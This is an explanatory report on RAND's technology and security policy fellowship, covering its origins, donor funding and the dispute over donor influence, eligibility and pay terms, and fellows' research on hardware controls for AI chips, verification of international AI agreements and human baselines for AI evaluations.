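# RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship: structure, eligibility and research areas

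## How the fellowship began and where it sits at RAND

The Technology and Security Policy Fellowship pays people to do policy research at RAND, an American research institute, with RAND experts as mentors. Fellows range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. They study technologies that affect security, especially artificial intelligence. RAND started the program in 2023 and has since renamed it after the center that houses it. RAND's *Site Map* now lists it as the "Center on AI, Security, and Technology Fellowship", though the old name still appears on job boards.

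Fellows mostly choose their own subjects. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk soon after the program opened, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told Jordan Schneider that fellows could decide how to spend about 80 percent of their time. The other 20 percent went to policy analysis for officials, a split that follows from how RAND earns its money. An undated recruitment notice under the old name, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, described a similar split, offering independent research and the option to work on client-sponsored projects for up to one day a week on average.

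### RAND and its two kinds of funding

RAND, whose name is a contraction of "research and development", began in 1946 as a research project of the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Defense is still a large part of its work, but it also studies health care, education and many other subjects, and runs a graduate school of public policy. RAND operates four federally funded research and development centers, which Matheny compared to think tanks for particular parts of the government. Three serve the Pentagon, the Air Force and the Army, and the fourth serves the Department of Homeland Security.

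Outside clients, often government agencies, sponsor most of RAND's research by paying it to answer a question. Matheny told Schneider that sponsors "own the question" while RAND owns the results. RAND's researchers push back when they think a client has framed a question badly, and Matheny estimated that they persuade the client perhaps a third of the time.

In donor-funded research, a foundation or wealthy individual gives RAND money for a broad purpose or for no particular purpose, and RAND's staff, rather than a client, decide what to study. RAND says in *How We're Funded* that it seeks these gifts because some questions are too big, too complex or too new for clients to take on. The fellowship is now part of the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), where RAND describes much of the research as "independently initiated and supported by donors".

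RAND as a whole gets far more money from government than from donors. US federal agencies supplied about $334 million, or 71 percent, of the $469.7 million in revenue that RAND reported for fiscal year 2025. Contributions and foundations together supplied $91.4 million, a little under a fifth. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which measure income differently, show contributions rising from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, while contracts and grants stayed flat at about $426 million. That rise may overstate the trend, because the accounts record an unconditional pledge in the year RAND receives it, so a few large pledges can inflate a single year's total.

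Two technical terms are common in the fellows' field. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI, and the processing power these supply. Policy researchers are interested in compute partly because it is physical, so governments can count advanced chips and restrict their sale more easily than they can stop an idea at a border.

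### From Matheny's arrival to the merger

Matheny became RAND's sixth president and chief executive on July 5, 2022. He had recently led White House policy on technology and national security (RAND, 2022), and before that he was founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. He had also directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for US intelligence agencies. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first weeks in the job, lists preventing technological disaster among his priorities, along with strengthening democracies and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's term for the declining role of facts in public life.

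In April 2023, nine months after Matheny started at RAND, Open Philanthropy gave the organization $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), Matheny designated the money for two new initiatives, a research fund and "a technology policy training program". RAND had issued its call for fellowship applications by the time of the ChinaTalk interview, shortly after his first anniversary there. Matheny also gave a practical motive. RAND had hired little during the pandemic, and he expected fellowships to help it recruit in areas such as AI and synthetic biology.

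The fellowship began at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (the TASP Center). The center's founding director was Jeff Alstott, whose career had been similar to Matheny's. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore, lists posts at IARPA and in the same two White House offices, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It describes the center's work as "policy R&D on technology competition and risks". The center was running by September 19, 2023, when Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee as its director. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cited the hearing in a footnote to a letter sent to Matheny a year later.

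On October 1, 2025, RAND merged the TASP Center with the Meselson Center to form RAND CAST. In its announcement, RAND said the TASP Center studied how "dual-use" technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, change global competition and threats. The Meselson Center had worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. Their subjects already overlapped, since the TASP Center counted biotechnology as a dual-use technology.

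Fellows now belong to RAND CAST, a center in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. Sella Nevo is the center's founding director. According to RAND's *Staff*, Bill Zito heads AI policy under Nevo, Erich Devendorf heads AI security, and Henry Willis heads work on biological risk and resilience. Steph Guerra runs AIxBio, RAND's name for work on the capabilities and risks that arise where AI and biotechnology overlap. Matan Chorev took over the division on March 12, 2026 (RAND, 2026). Its former head, Jim Mitre, had become RAND's chief research officer in January (RAND, 2026).

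RAND lists several other units in the same division as RAND CAST, including a China center, a forecasting initiative and a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Matheny described RAND to Schneider as a matrix in which departments hire and mentor researchers while divisions run the projects, so a researcher can work on projects in more than one division. RAND CAST accordingly draws researchers from throughout RAND, along with students from the graduate school.

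### The Open Philanthropy gifts

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, followed its first gift with at least five more in the same line of funding.

| Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; RAND's graduate school; a China research center; research fund |
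| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | TASP Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program; RAND's graduate school; a China research center; research fund |

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) places the $5 million gift in 2024 but doesn't give a month. The $6 million gift has no published date, but Open Philanthropy recorded it as following "our July 2024 support", and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) uses the same wording. The July support is most likely the $5 million gift. The $6 million gift came later, probably before May 2025, since otherwise the May gift would have been the natural one to cite.

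The six gifts total $32 million, but that is not the fellowship's budget. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to use all of the money, and he spread most of it over several programs. At least four of the gifts, together worth $21 million, went partly to the training program, but Open Philanthropy did not publish how he divided them. For instance, the $2.5 million gift from 2024 had to cover both training and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy. The total excludes a separate $14 million Open Philanthropy gift for biosecurity, which went partly toward training people for that field.

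The gift records do not name the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship either. Identifying it as the "technology policy training program" is a fairly safe inference, because the first gift's title includes the word "Fellowships" and RAND was advertising a new technology policy fellowship within months. The phrase could instead refer to degree courses at RAND's graduate school, which now teaches technology policy, but the records for October 2023 and May 2025 list the school separately, which makes that less likely. It is less clear whether the $6 million for the TASP Center funded the fellowship. The center housed the fellows, but it could have spent the money on them, on staff or on any of its other work.

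The old center no longer exists, but the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still supports RAND's work. RAND lists it among the division's philanthropic supporters, along with Good Ventures, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and more than a dozen others. RAND's list of funders for fiscal 2025 also includes, under "Unrestricted Gifts", money that Coefficient Giving recommended.

### The dispute over donor influence

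These gifts became a political issue through President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. That December, Politico reported that RAND personnel had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order and had been especially involved in section 4, which required developers of powerful AI models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

Senator Ted Cruz took up Politico's reporting in the September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* attributes to him. Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official was Alstott, who had testified on September 19, about six weeks before the order came out. Cruz also pointed to the $16 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND in 2023, and to links between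 RAND and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. One of these links was Matheny's seat on a trust that oversees Anthropic, for which Cruz cited a year-old announcement. He concluded that RAND had helped write rules that favored established AI companies, and he made this part of a broader charge that the administration was using AI policy to censor speech.

The letter is a partisan document from the last weeks of a presidential campaign, and some of its claims are sounder than others. The $16 million figure is correct, as the sum of the first two gifts. Calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" is wrong, since its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic. The match between Alstott's recommendations and the order is decent evidence that RAND had influence, but much weaker evidence that a donor steered RAND, because policy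 institutes try to get officials to adopt their recommendations whoever funds them.

The fellowship has only a minor part in this dispute. Cruz asked RAND to identify any employees, fellows or contractors who had worked on the order, but he did not accuse fellows of drafting it. He also discussed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, another organization that Open Philanthropy funds, which places AI staff in federal agencies and in think tanks including RAND. Matheny sat on its board. Fellows whom Horizon places at RAND hold a Horizon fellowship, so criticism of that program does not automatically apply to RAND's own.

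RAND disputed the extent of its role. A spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, which Cruz cited and dismissed as an attempt to minimize RAND's involvement. After Biden left office, a spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. This denial does not contradict Politico's account, which concerned RAND's staff. It is slightly at odds with Cruz's statement that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting, but RAND could have helped without its president's involvement.

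The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records from a Freedom of Information Act request to describe how Matheny, while at the White House and before he joined RAND, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university under a law that lets agencies borrow outside experts. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and was almost its only funder. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later backed the limits on chip exports to China that Buchanan had helped design. The newspaper reported that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth some $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Buchanan said he had complied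 with all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper asked RAND for comment from Matheny and reported no answer.

That story is relevant here because it involves the same funder and the same executive as RAND's gifts, though it doesn't concern those gifts directly. The Washington Examiner's point that donors often back people who already agree with them also applies to RAND. Their money can give their preferences more weight in policy debates without anyone taking instructions.

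RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias "regardless of the sponsor", and its publications repeat versions of this claim. *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, for example, includes a notice that RAND bases its findings on data and evidence, and that these findings need not match its donors' preferences. RAND's *Research Integrity* lists procedures that support the claim, including staff training, screening projects for conflicts of interest, and disclosing who funded each published study.

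RAND's disclosure rules are a reasonable defense against a donor who wants a particular finding, but they do less to limit a donor's influence over which subjects get studied. When Open Philanthropy pays for a training program out of its budget for risks from advanced AI, more people will end up studying those risks, however honest each study is. Whether that is a distortion or a useful correction depends largely on how neglected one thinks the subject was in 2023.

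## Who can apply, and how the terms have changed

The fellowship is open to people with very little experience or a great deal, and fellows can work full-time or part-time. The main restriction is that applicants must be eligible for a US or UK security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information, granted after a background check. This excludes most people who are citizens of neither country, although some non-citizens living in the UK can apply.

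The terms have circulated mostly through job boards, and RAND's own fellowship page takes precedence where a listing differs from it. Three versions appeared on a job board for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The first, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, was listed in July 2025. By February 2026 it had been replaced by a rewritten text with the same title, and by May the board listed *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, which uses the fellowship's new name. The February and May versions are labeled as AI-generated, so small differences in wording may not reflect any decision by RAND.

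| | July 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One year, then up to two more | Typically six months, renewable up to three years | Typically six months, renewable up to three years |
| Hours | Full- or part-time | Full- or part-time | Full- or part-time |
| Place | Remote or any RAND office | Remote or in an office, in the US or UK | Remote or in a US or UK office, with San Francisco or Washington preferred |
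| Pay | Not given | $40,000 to $200,000 for US fellows, plus help with health and dental insurance; UK pay depends on experience | $40,000 to $200,000 for US fellows, plus help with health and dental insurance; UK pay depends on experience |
| Client work | Up to one day a week on average | Up to one day a week | Not mentioned |
| Clearance | Not mentioned | Must be able to obtain and keep a US or UK clearance | Must be able to obtain and keep a US or UK clearance |

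The dates in the table are when copies were saved, so they do not show when RAND changed a rule. The July text was still on the board in mid-November 2025. The February text still referred to the TASP Center four months after RAND had merged it into RAND CAST, so the board can be months out of date. The gaps in the July column are also weak evidence, because that version was two short paragraphs long and may have left out pay and clearance. The clearance rule probably predates the six-month term, since it also appeared with the older term of one to three years.

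The maximum stay is three years in every version, but the first commitment has shrunk from a year to six months. A shorter term is easier to fit around a degree or a leave of absence, but a fellow who wants a full year now needs a renewal. RAND does not explain in the listings how it decides on renewals.

Applicants can't learn much from a pay range as wide as $40,000 to $200,000. Neither listing specifies whether the figure covers a year or a six-month term, or whether RAND reduces it for part-time work. *Students Can Earn Up to $40,000 Through Prestigious Policy Fellowship*, an undated student newsletter from That Black Chemist, gives the range as annual and based on experience. That is the natural reading, but the newsletter is a weak source. Its headline presents the bottom of the range as the most a student could earn, which may be a guess.

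RAND's other programs offer a comparison. The *Graduate Student Summer Associate Program* will pay about $15,000 for 12 weeks of full-time work in 2027, or roughly $65,000 a year. The one-year *Stanton Fellows* program in nuclear security pays doctoral students $75,000 and postdoctoral researchers $110,000. If $40,000 is the annual rate for a full-time undergraduate, it is low by RAND's standards, while $200,000 is far above what the Stanton program pays a postdoctoral researcher.

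### The clearance rule

Applicants do not need to hold a clearance, but they must be able to get and keep one. A US clearance requires US citizenship, and a UK clearance requires either UK citizenship or having lived in the UK for at least 12 months. The February listing also required the right to work in whichever country the fellow would work in, while the May listing mentions this requirement only for the UK.

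80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, described the fellowship more simply on its job board in June 2026, as one for "US or UK citizens". That is a fair summary for most people, but it wrongly excludes non-citizens who have lived in Britain long enough to qualify.

The listings do not give a reason for the rule. The most likely reason is that federal agencies supply most of RAND's revenue and some of their projects involve classified material. But a clearance can take months to process, so a fellow on a six-month term might leave before receiving one. For six-month terms, the rule may do more to limit who can join than to staff classified projects.

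Four hypothetical applicants show how the terms work in practice.

Undergraduates can apply. A US citizen in the third year of a bachelor's degree, for example, could work part-time and remotely during the academic year or take a semester off for a six-month term. The pay would probably be near the bottom of the range, so six months of full-time work might pay about $20,000 if the published figures are annual. A classmate from India or Brazil would normally be ineligible.

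A US green-card holder is a permanent resident but not a citizen, and so fails the American half of the rule. British citizenship or a year's residence in the UK might satisfy the other half. The listings do not specify whether the clearance has to match the country of work, so it is unclear whether RAND would then let that person work from a US office. For most green-card holders, a RAND CAST residency, a fixed-term staff job, is the better prospect. In *AI Policy Resident* (2026), a job advert from April, RAND preferred candidates who could obtain a US clearance but did not require this or mention citizenship.

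Someone who is a citizen of neither country but has lived in the UK for two years passes the 12-month residence test. Their visa is more likely to be an obstacle, because they need the right to work in the UK, and a student visa or one tied to another employer might not allow a RAND fellowship. The listings do not mention visa sponsorship. Passing the residence test also does not guarantee a clearance, since the government decides that.

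A mid-career US official who wants to work part-time fits the terms well. Officials in security jobs have often held a clearance, and the top of the pay range is realistic for someone senior. An official who planned to stay in government would need their agency's permission for outside work, which could be harder to get than the fellowship. The listings set no minimum number of hours, so the official would have to ask RAND how few it would accept.

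### What fellows do

According to the July 2025 listing, the fellowship's purpose was to develop "new generations of policy analysts and implementors". By 2026, the listings placed fellows' own research within the center's focus areas. Those areas are broad, but a fellow who wanted to study something else would presumably struggle to find a mentor.

The terms of the Stanton fellowship include the same one-day-a-week allowance for client work, in nearly identical words, which suggests that RAND borrowed a standard arrangement when it designed the newer program. The allowance lets fellows see how RAND works for a government client while leaving most of the week for their own project. A full day would be 40 percent of a half-time fellow's week, and it is unclear from the listings whether the limit shrinks with a fellow's hours.

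The May 2026 listing does not mention client work. RAND may have dropped the option after the merger, but an omission from a four-point summary written by AI is poor evidence of that.

There appear to be no public figures on the fellowship's applications, places or acceptance rates, and no public account of how RAND assigns mentors. RAND CAST's staff page names eight leaders and no fellows, so it can't be used to count them. RAND does publish these details for its summer program. Several hundred graduate students apply to be summer associates each year, and fewer than 10 percent receive offers. RAND expects to place 15 to 20 summer associates with mentors in 2027. It matches them to mentors and projects by skills, interests and expertise, and only projects with funding to support a student can take one.

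The fellowship's acceptance rate can't be reliably inferred from the summer program's. Summer associates must be graduate students, normally in at least their second year, and they join projects that are already funded. Fellows come from a wider range of career stages and mostly propose their own work. The clearance rule also excludes many potential applicants before RAND reads any applications.

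### Fellows' backgrounds and later jobs

Biographies of seven current and former fellows show that RAND has accepted people across the full range of experience it advertises. These seven were profiled because of their work, so they are probably more accomplished than the typical fellow. Some of the biographies may also be out of date.

The most senior of the seven is Matt Chessen, a former career diplomat. *Matt Chessen*, a contributor page on the national security law site Lawfare, says Chessen was previously deputy science and technology adviser to the US Secretary of State and led the State Department's AI strategy in that post. As a fellow, Chessen led initiatives at RAND, a much larger role than the word "fellowship" might suggest. Christian Chung also came from government, after more than a decade in US intelligence. *Christian Chung*, from the Center for a New American Security, a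 Washington think tank, describes Chung in 2025 as simultaneously a fellow, a doctoral student at Princeton and a Navy Reserve intelligence officer, which is good evidence that fellows can actually work part-time.

At the other end of the experience range, Ashley Lin became a fellow before finishing her bachelor's degree at Georgetown, where she was also pursuing a master's. Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin* lists earlier research for Georgetown's CSET, US Southern Command and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology competition. The fellowship is "open to all experience levels," but undergraduates who apply will probably compete with people who have similar experience. Marianne Lu also appears to have joined early in her career, but Lawfare's *Marianne Lu* lists only the fellowship and a Stanford degree, so it's hard to be sure.

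The others have technical training. Gabriel Kulp has a master's degree in computer science and was working toward a doctorate in AI while a fellow, according to *Gabriel Kulp*, a profile from MATS, an AI safety research program. Kevin Wei studied mathematics and statistics, computer science, global affairs and law, and had worked in the technology industry. Gaurav Sett holds two computer science degrees from Georgia Tech and had interned as a data scientist at the Federal Reserve Board and elsewhere.

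Of the seven, only Wei and Sett are described in their biographies as former fellows, and both kept a connection with RAND. RAND lists Wei as a fellow from 2023 to 2025 and then as an adjunct technical analyst in the TASP Center. Sett became a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school and a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, according to IFP's *Gaurav Sett*. Both cases fit Matheny's hope that the fellowship would help RAND recruit, but they are too few to show what fellows usually do next, and neither is an example of a fellow moving to a government job.

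RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate*, a staff advert from summer 2025, lists a wider set of destinations, but for alumni of the TASP Center as a whole. The center employed researchers and residents as well as fellows, so some destinations on the list may have no connection to the fellowship.

### Fellows and residents

RAND CAST's fellows are easy to confuse with its residents, who work on many of the same subjects. Residents are employees with job descriptions, and they have less freedom to choose a subject and more duties to the center. The April 2026 advert was for an AI policy resident who would follow AI law and policy, lead or contribute to research, and support the center's senior staff.

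The residency is also more secure. It lasts three years and can lead to renewal or longer-term employment, whereas a fellow starts with six months and needs several renewals to stay that long. RAND advertised resident salaries of $110,900 to $152,500 at the lower of two grades and $126,400 to $183,300 at the higher. Residents get health, life and disability insurance, a savings plan and paid time off, while the published help for US fellows covers only health and dental insurance. The fellowship's pay range goes up to $200,000, so a senior fellow could still earn more than any resident hired through that advert.

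Hiring is more formal for residents. The lower grade requires a relevant doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience or a bachelor's degree with five. The higher grade requires three more years of experience at each degree level. Candidates must submit a cover letter, a detailed resume and a writing sample, which can be a course paper. The fellowship listings set no degree requirement and do not describe what an application should contain.

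RAND has also recruited residents in rounds with deadlines, whereas the fellowship listings have no closing date. The summer 2025 listing *AI Policy Research Resident* had a July 27 application deadline and offered full-time or part-time work on a fixed term.

A US undergraduate could become a fellow but would not meet the minimum qualifications for a residency. The clearance rule excludes a green-card holder with a doctorate from the fellowship, but that person could compete for a residency. It is a little odd that the program for newcomers has the stricter rule, especially when residents do similar work without a clearance. RAND has not explained the difference, though it may want every fellow to be able to move onto government projects later.

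### Whether applications are open

It is unclear whether RAND is taking applications for the fellowship in December 2026. The program still seems to exist, because RAND listed it on its site map in August under the new name, so someone had updated the entry since the merger. But the entry has no dates, and a site map can keep a link long after a program stops recruiting.

Two other pages leave the fellowship out. In late November, RAND's *Educational Opportunities* covered the summer program, the graduate school, the Stanton fellowship and fellowships for military and homeland security staff. This omission matters less than the one on the RAND CAST page, because *Educational Opportunities* also leaves out the Faculty Leaders Program, which is on the site map too. In October, the RAND CAST page's "Get Involved" section directed people to staff jobs and mentioned students at RAND's graduate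 school, but not fellows. A center actively looking for fellows would probably have mentioned them there, although the section does link to a page with more details.

The student newsletter described applications as "open year-round", which fits the absence of a deadline in the other listings. But it used the old name and has no date, so it doesn't show whether RAND still accepts applications that way. Most likely, RAND has kept the fellowship and recruits quietly or intermittently. A pause in recruitment would fit the evidence nearly as well, so an applicant would need to check with RAND CAST before preparing anything.

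## What fellows researched at the TASP Center, 2023 to 2025

By the summer of 2025, the TASP Center had at least three teams working on AI. RAND described these teams in adverts for staff, not fellows, so the descriptions show where fellows worked but not necessarily what each fellow did.

The Technology Policy and Governance team gave US and European decision-makers analysis and recommendations on frontier AI and national security. It did both rapid work for officials and slower research for publication. RAND cited the team's responses to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan as a recent example of its work. New recruits might work on subjects such as US administrative law, China's AI industry, energy supply and planning for "loss-of-control events", in which people can no longer control an AI system.

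The Geopolitics of AGI team studied how artificial general intelligence could affect national security and relations between states, and worked on a US strategy for it. Its publications included *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* and *Managing AI's Economic Future*.

The AI Capability Evaluations team tested whether frontier models could help someone do serious harm. In June 2025 it was focusing on biological risk. According to RAND, its researchers would work out how an attack might happen, identify the steps most likely to hold an attacker back, and test how well AI performed on them. The work required biosecurity experts and machine learning engineers as well as policy researchers.

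RAND also said in the adverts that the White House, federal agencies, the EU and UK governments and industry leaders had used the center's research, but it did not say which studies they used or how. The papers that fellows co-wrote are better evidence of the fellows' own work, and the record is clearest for two fellows, Gabriel Kulp and Kevin Wei.

### Controls built into AI chips

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but sellers have little control over chips after shipping them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets. One response is to restrict sales to countries that smugglers use as stopovers, but that also hurts legitimate buyers there.

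In January 2024, Kulp and six co-authors suggested another response in a RAND working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which was to build limits on a chip's use into the chip itself. Its subtitle refers to "technical solutions to exempt" products in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover high-performance AI chips. If a chip could enforce its own limits, the government might safely allow its sale to customers who could not buy an ordinary one. According to RAND's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper also analyzes how attackers might defeat such controls and how designers could protect them.

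Kulp's biographies do not give the start date of his fellowship, so he may not yet have been a fellow when this paper came out. He was one by May 2025, when *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explained the 2024 proposals and extended them. The two mechanisms from the RAND paper are the "fixed set" and offline licensing.

With a fixed set, a manufacturer would sell chips in preassembled groups, or pods. The chips in a pod could exchange data with each other at full speed, but only slowly with anything outside it. A buyer could use a pod for smaller jobs but would struggle to combine many pods to train a frontier model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. The chips would test themselves for altered firmware or extra hardware and stop working if they detected either.

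A buyer might get around this limit by compromising only a few chips. Pods of chips can train on separate batches of data and then share their averaged results, which the compromised chips could carry between pods. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections, which would weaken the limit even if nobody tampered with it. Another problem is that chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a broken chip is hard to replace in a set that is supposed to be fixed.

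Offline licensing would let a chip run at full power only while it had a valid license, a digital key good for a certain amount of computing. The chip would measure its own use, for instance by counting clock cycles, the basic steps of a processor's operation. When the license ran out, the chip would shut down or slow down until the owner obtained another. A regulator could then disable or slow a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its license.

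O'Gara and colleagues describe fixes for the obvious ways to cheat with a license. The issuer would sign each license cryptographically so that the chip could reject forgeries. Numbering the licenses would stop an owner from reusing an old one, and tying each license to one chip's ID would stop the owner from copying it to other chips. Protecting the chip itself is harder, because an owner who can falsify the meter or prevent the chip from slowing down doesn't need a license.

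Versions of this technology already exist. Intel sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed similar licenses ten days before the RAND paper appeared and also pointed to commercial uses. But Intel's customers have much less reason to attack the system than a government that wants a banned supercomputer. CNAS accepted that existing technology would need hardening before anyone could rely on it against an adversary.

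Chip security has mostly protected owners from outsiders, but here the likely attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure would give stronger protection but make cooling and repairs harder, and even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. Controls that require a new chip design could take several years to reach production, and manufacturers would be selling chips without them in the meantime. O'Gara and colleagues also acknowledge the political objection that a government able to monitor and switch off chips could abuse that power.

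The 2025 paper also covered location checks, which are less drastic. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The reply time gives a rough distance, and several servers together can estimate the chip's location. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away, which a regulator can treat as suspicious. More serious attacks would be using a fast private line to make the chip seem closer to a server than it is, or copying the secret key to a decoy chip in an approved country.

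### What happened to chip controls after 2024

Location checks have made the most political progress. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which covers the same two export categories as the RAND paper. The overlap is not evidence that the paper influenced the bill, because any bill on restricted AI chips would probably start with those categories.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count as such a mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random, because an owner with advance warning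 can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, but Commerce could choose a different mechanism or require surprise visits.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill's success. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Still, in December 2025 the company had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in.

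By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chip Security Act is very likely one of them, since Newsroom America listed it among three candidates in November. Congress had not yet passed the package.

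The committee's text is narrower than what Kulp and his co-authors had in mind in 2024. It covers finding out where chips have gone, but not disabling them or preventing their owners from building large clusters. The 2024 paper also treated chip controls as a possible reason to permit exports. The main bill in the December package would instead ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so Congress seems to want tracking in addition to a ban.

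### Verifying agreements about large-scale AI

Kulp also studied how rival governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) sets out six ways to do this for large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It draws on a review of existing research, interviews with 18 experts and a framework adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. Kulp was a fellow in May 2025, so he was probably still one when the paper came out.

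Suppose governments agreed that, before widely releasing powerful models, companies must test whether the models could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model a company declared was the one it trained and released, and that the test results were genuine. They would also have to account for all the computing in known data centers and rule out hidden ones. The arrangement would be about as reliable as its weakest check, because a cheating government would target whichever was easiest to fool.

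Baker and colleagues call each of the six approaches a "layer". They designed every layer to cover all four checks, so that if one layer failed, another could still catch a violation.

| Layer | What it could detect | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Differences between a chip's logged activity and the work its owner declared | Secure, well-vetted chip designs, and a way to verify code that someone has disguised; older chips may need replacing |
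| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared work | Suitable taps, and a method for proving that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work does not account for | Reliable estimates of how much power a given job should use, tests for faked data and code, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about, including hidden data centers | Little new technology needed, but success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
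| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of what a company or government has done | Little new technology needed, but some people lie well, and better lie detectors would be open to abuse |
| National intelligence | Violations at any stage, through spies, hacking or intercepted communications | Already in use, but other countries may not be able to check the findings |

A power meter cannot show what a chip is computing, so inspectors would first rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They would then compare the total computing needed for all the declared work with the amount implied by the power readings. A large gap would suggest that the data center had done work its owner did not declare.

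Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and concluded that states could eventually use all six layers. They accept that a plausible answer is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived attack by a capable government. They expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. Governments could use whistleblowers and interviews much sooner, but it is hard to know how well these would work. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on information from people, with the more precise technical checks added later, if at all.

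The plan would also miss some dangerous activity. A government might do serious harm by running an existing frontier model on fairly few chips, which would be hard to detect with most of the layers. Lowering the threshold would mean inspecting many more ordinary computer users. The paper also doesn't specify what the rules should be, so inspectors could confirm that a model had passed a test without anyone knowing whether the test measured the right danger.

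### Comparing AI with people

Kevin Wei worked on this measurement problem. A model's score on a biology test, for example, means little to an official who does not know how well biologists do on the same questions. Researchers therefore often compare AI with a human baseline, the score people get on the test. But the comparison can mislead if the people were badly chosen, had too little time or could not use tools the AI had.

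In a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading academic meeting, Wei and eight co-authors argued that human baselines "need rigor and transparency". They offered recommendations and a checklist for reporting them. RAND lists the paper, which came out in the final year of the fellowship, among Wei's selected work.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a separate standard from August 2025 for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. They should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another comparison,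 such as expert judgment.

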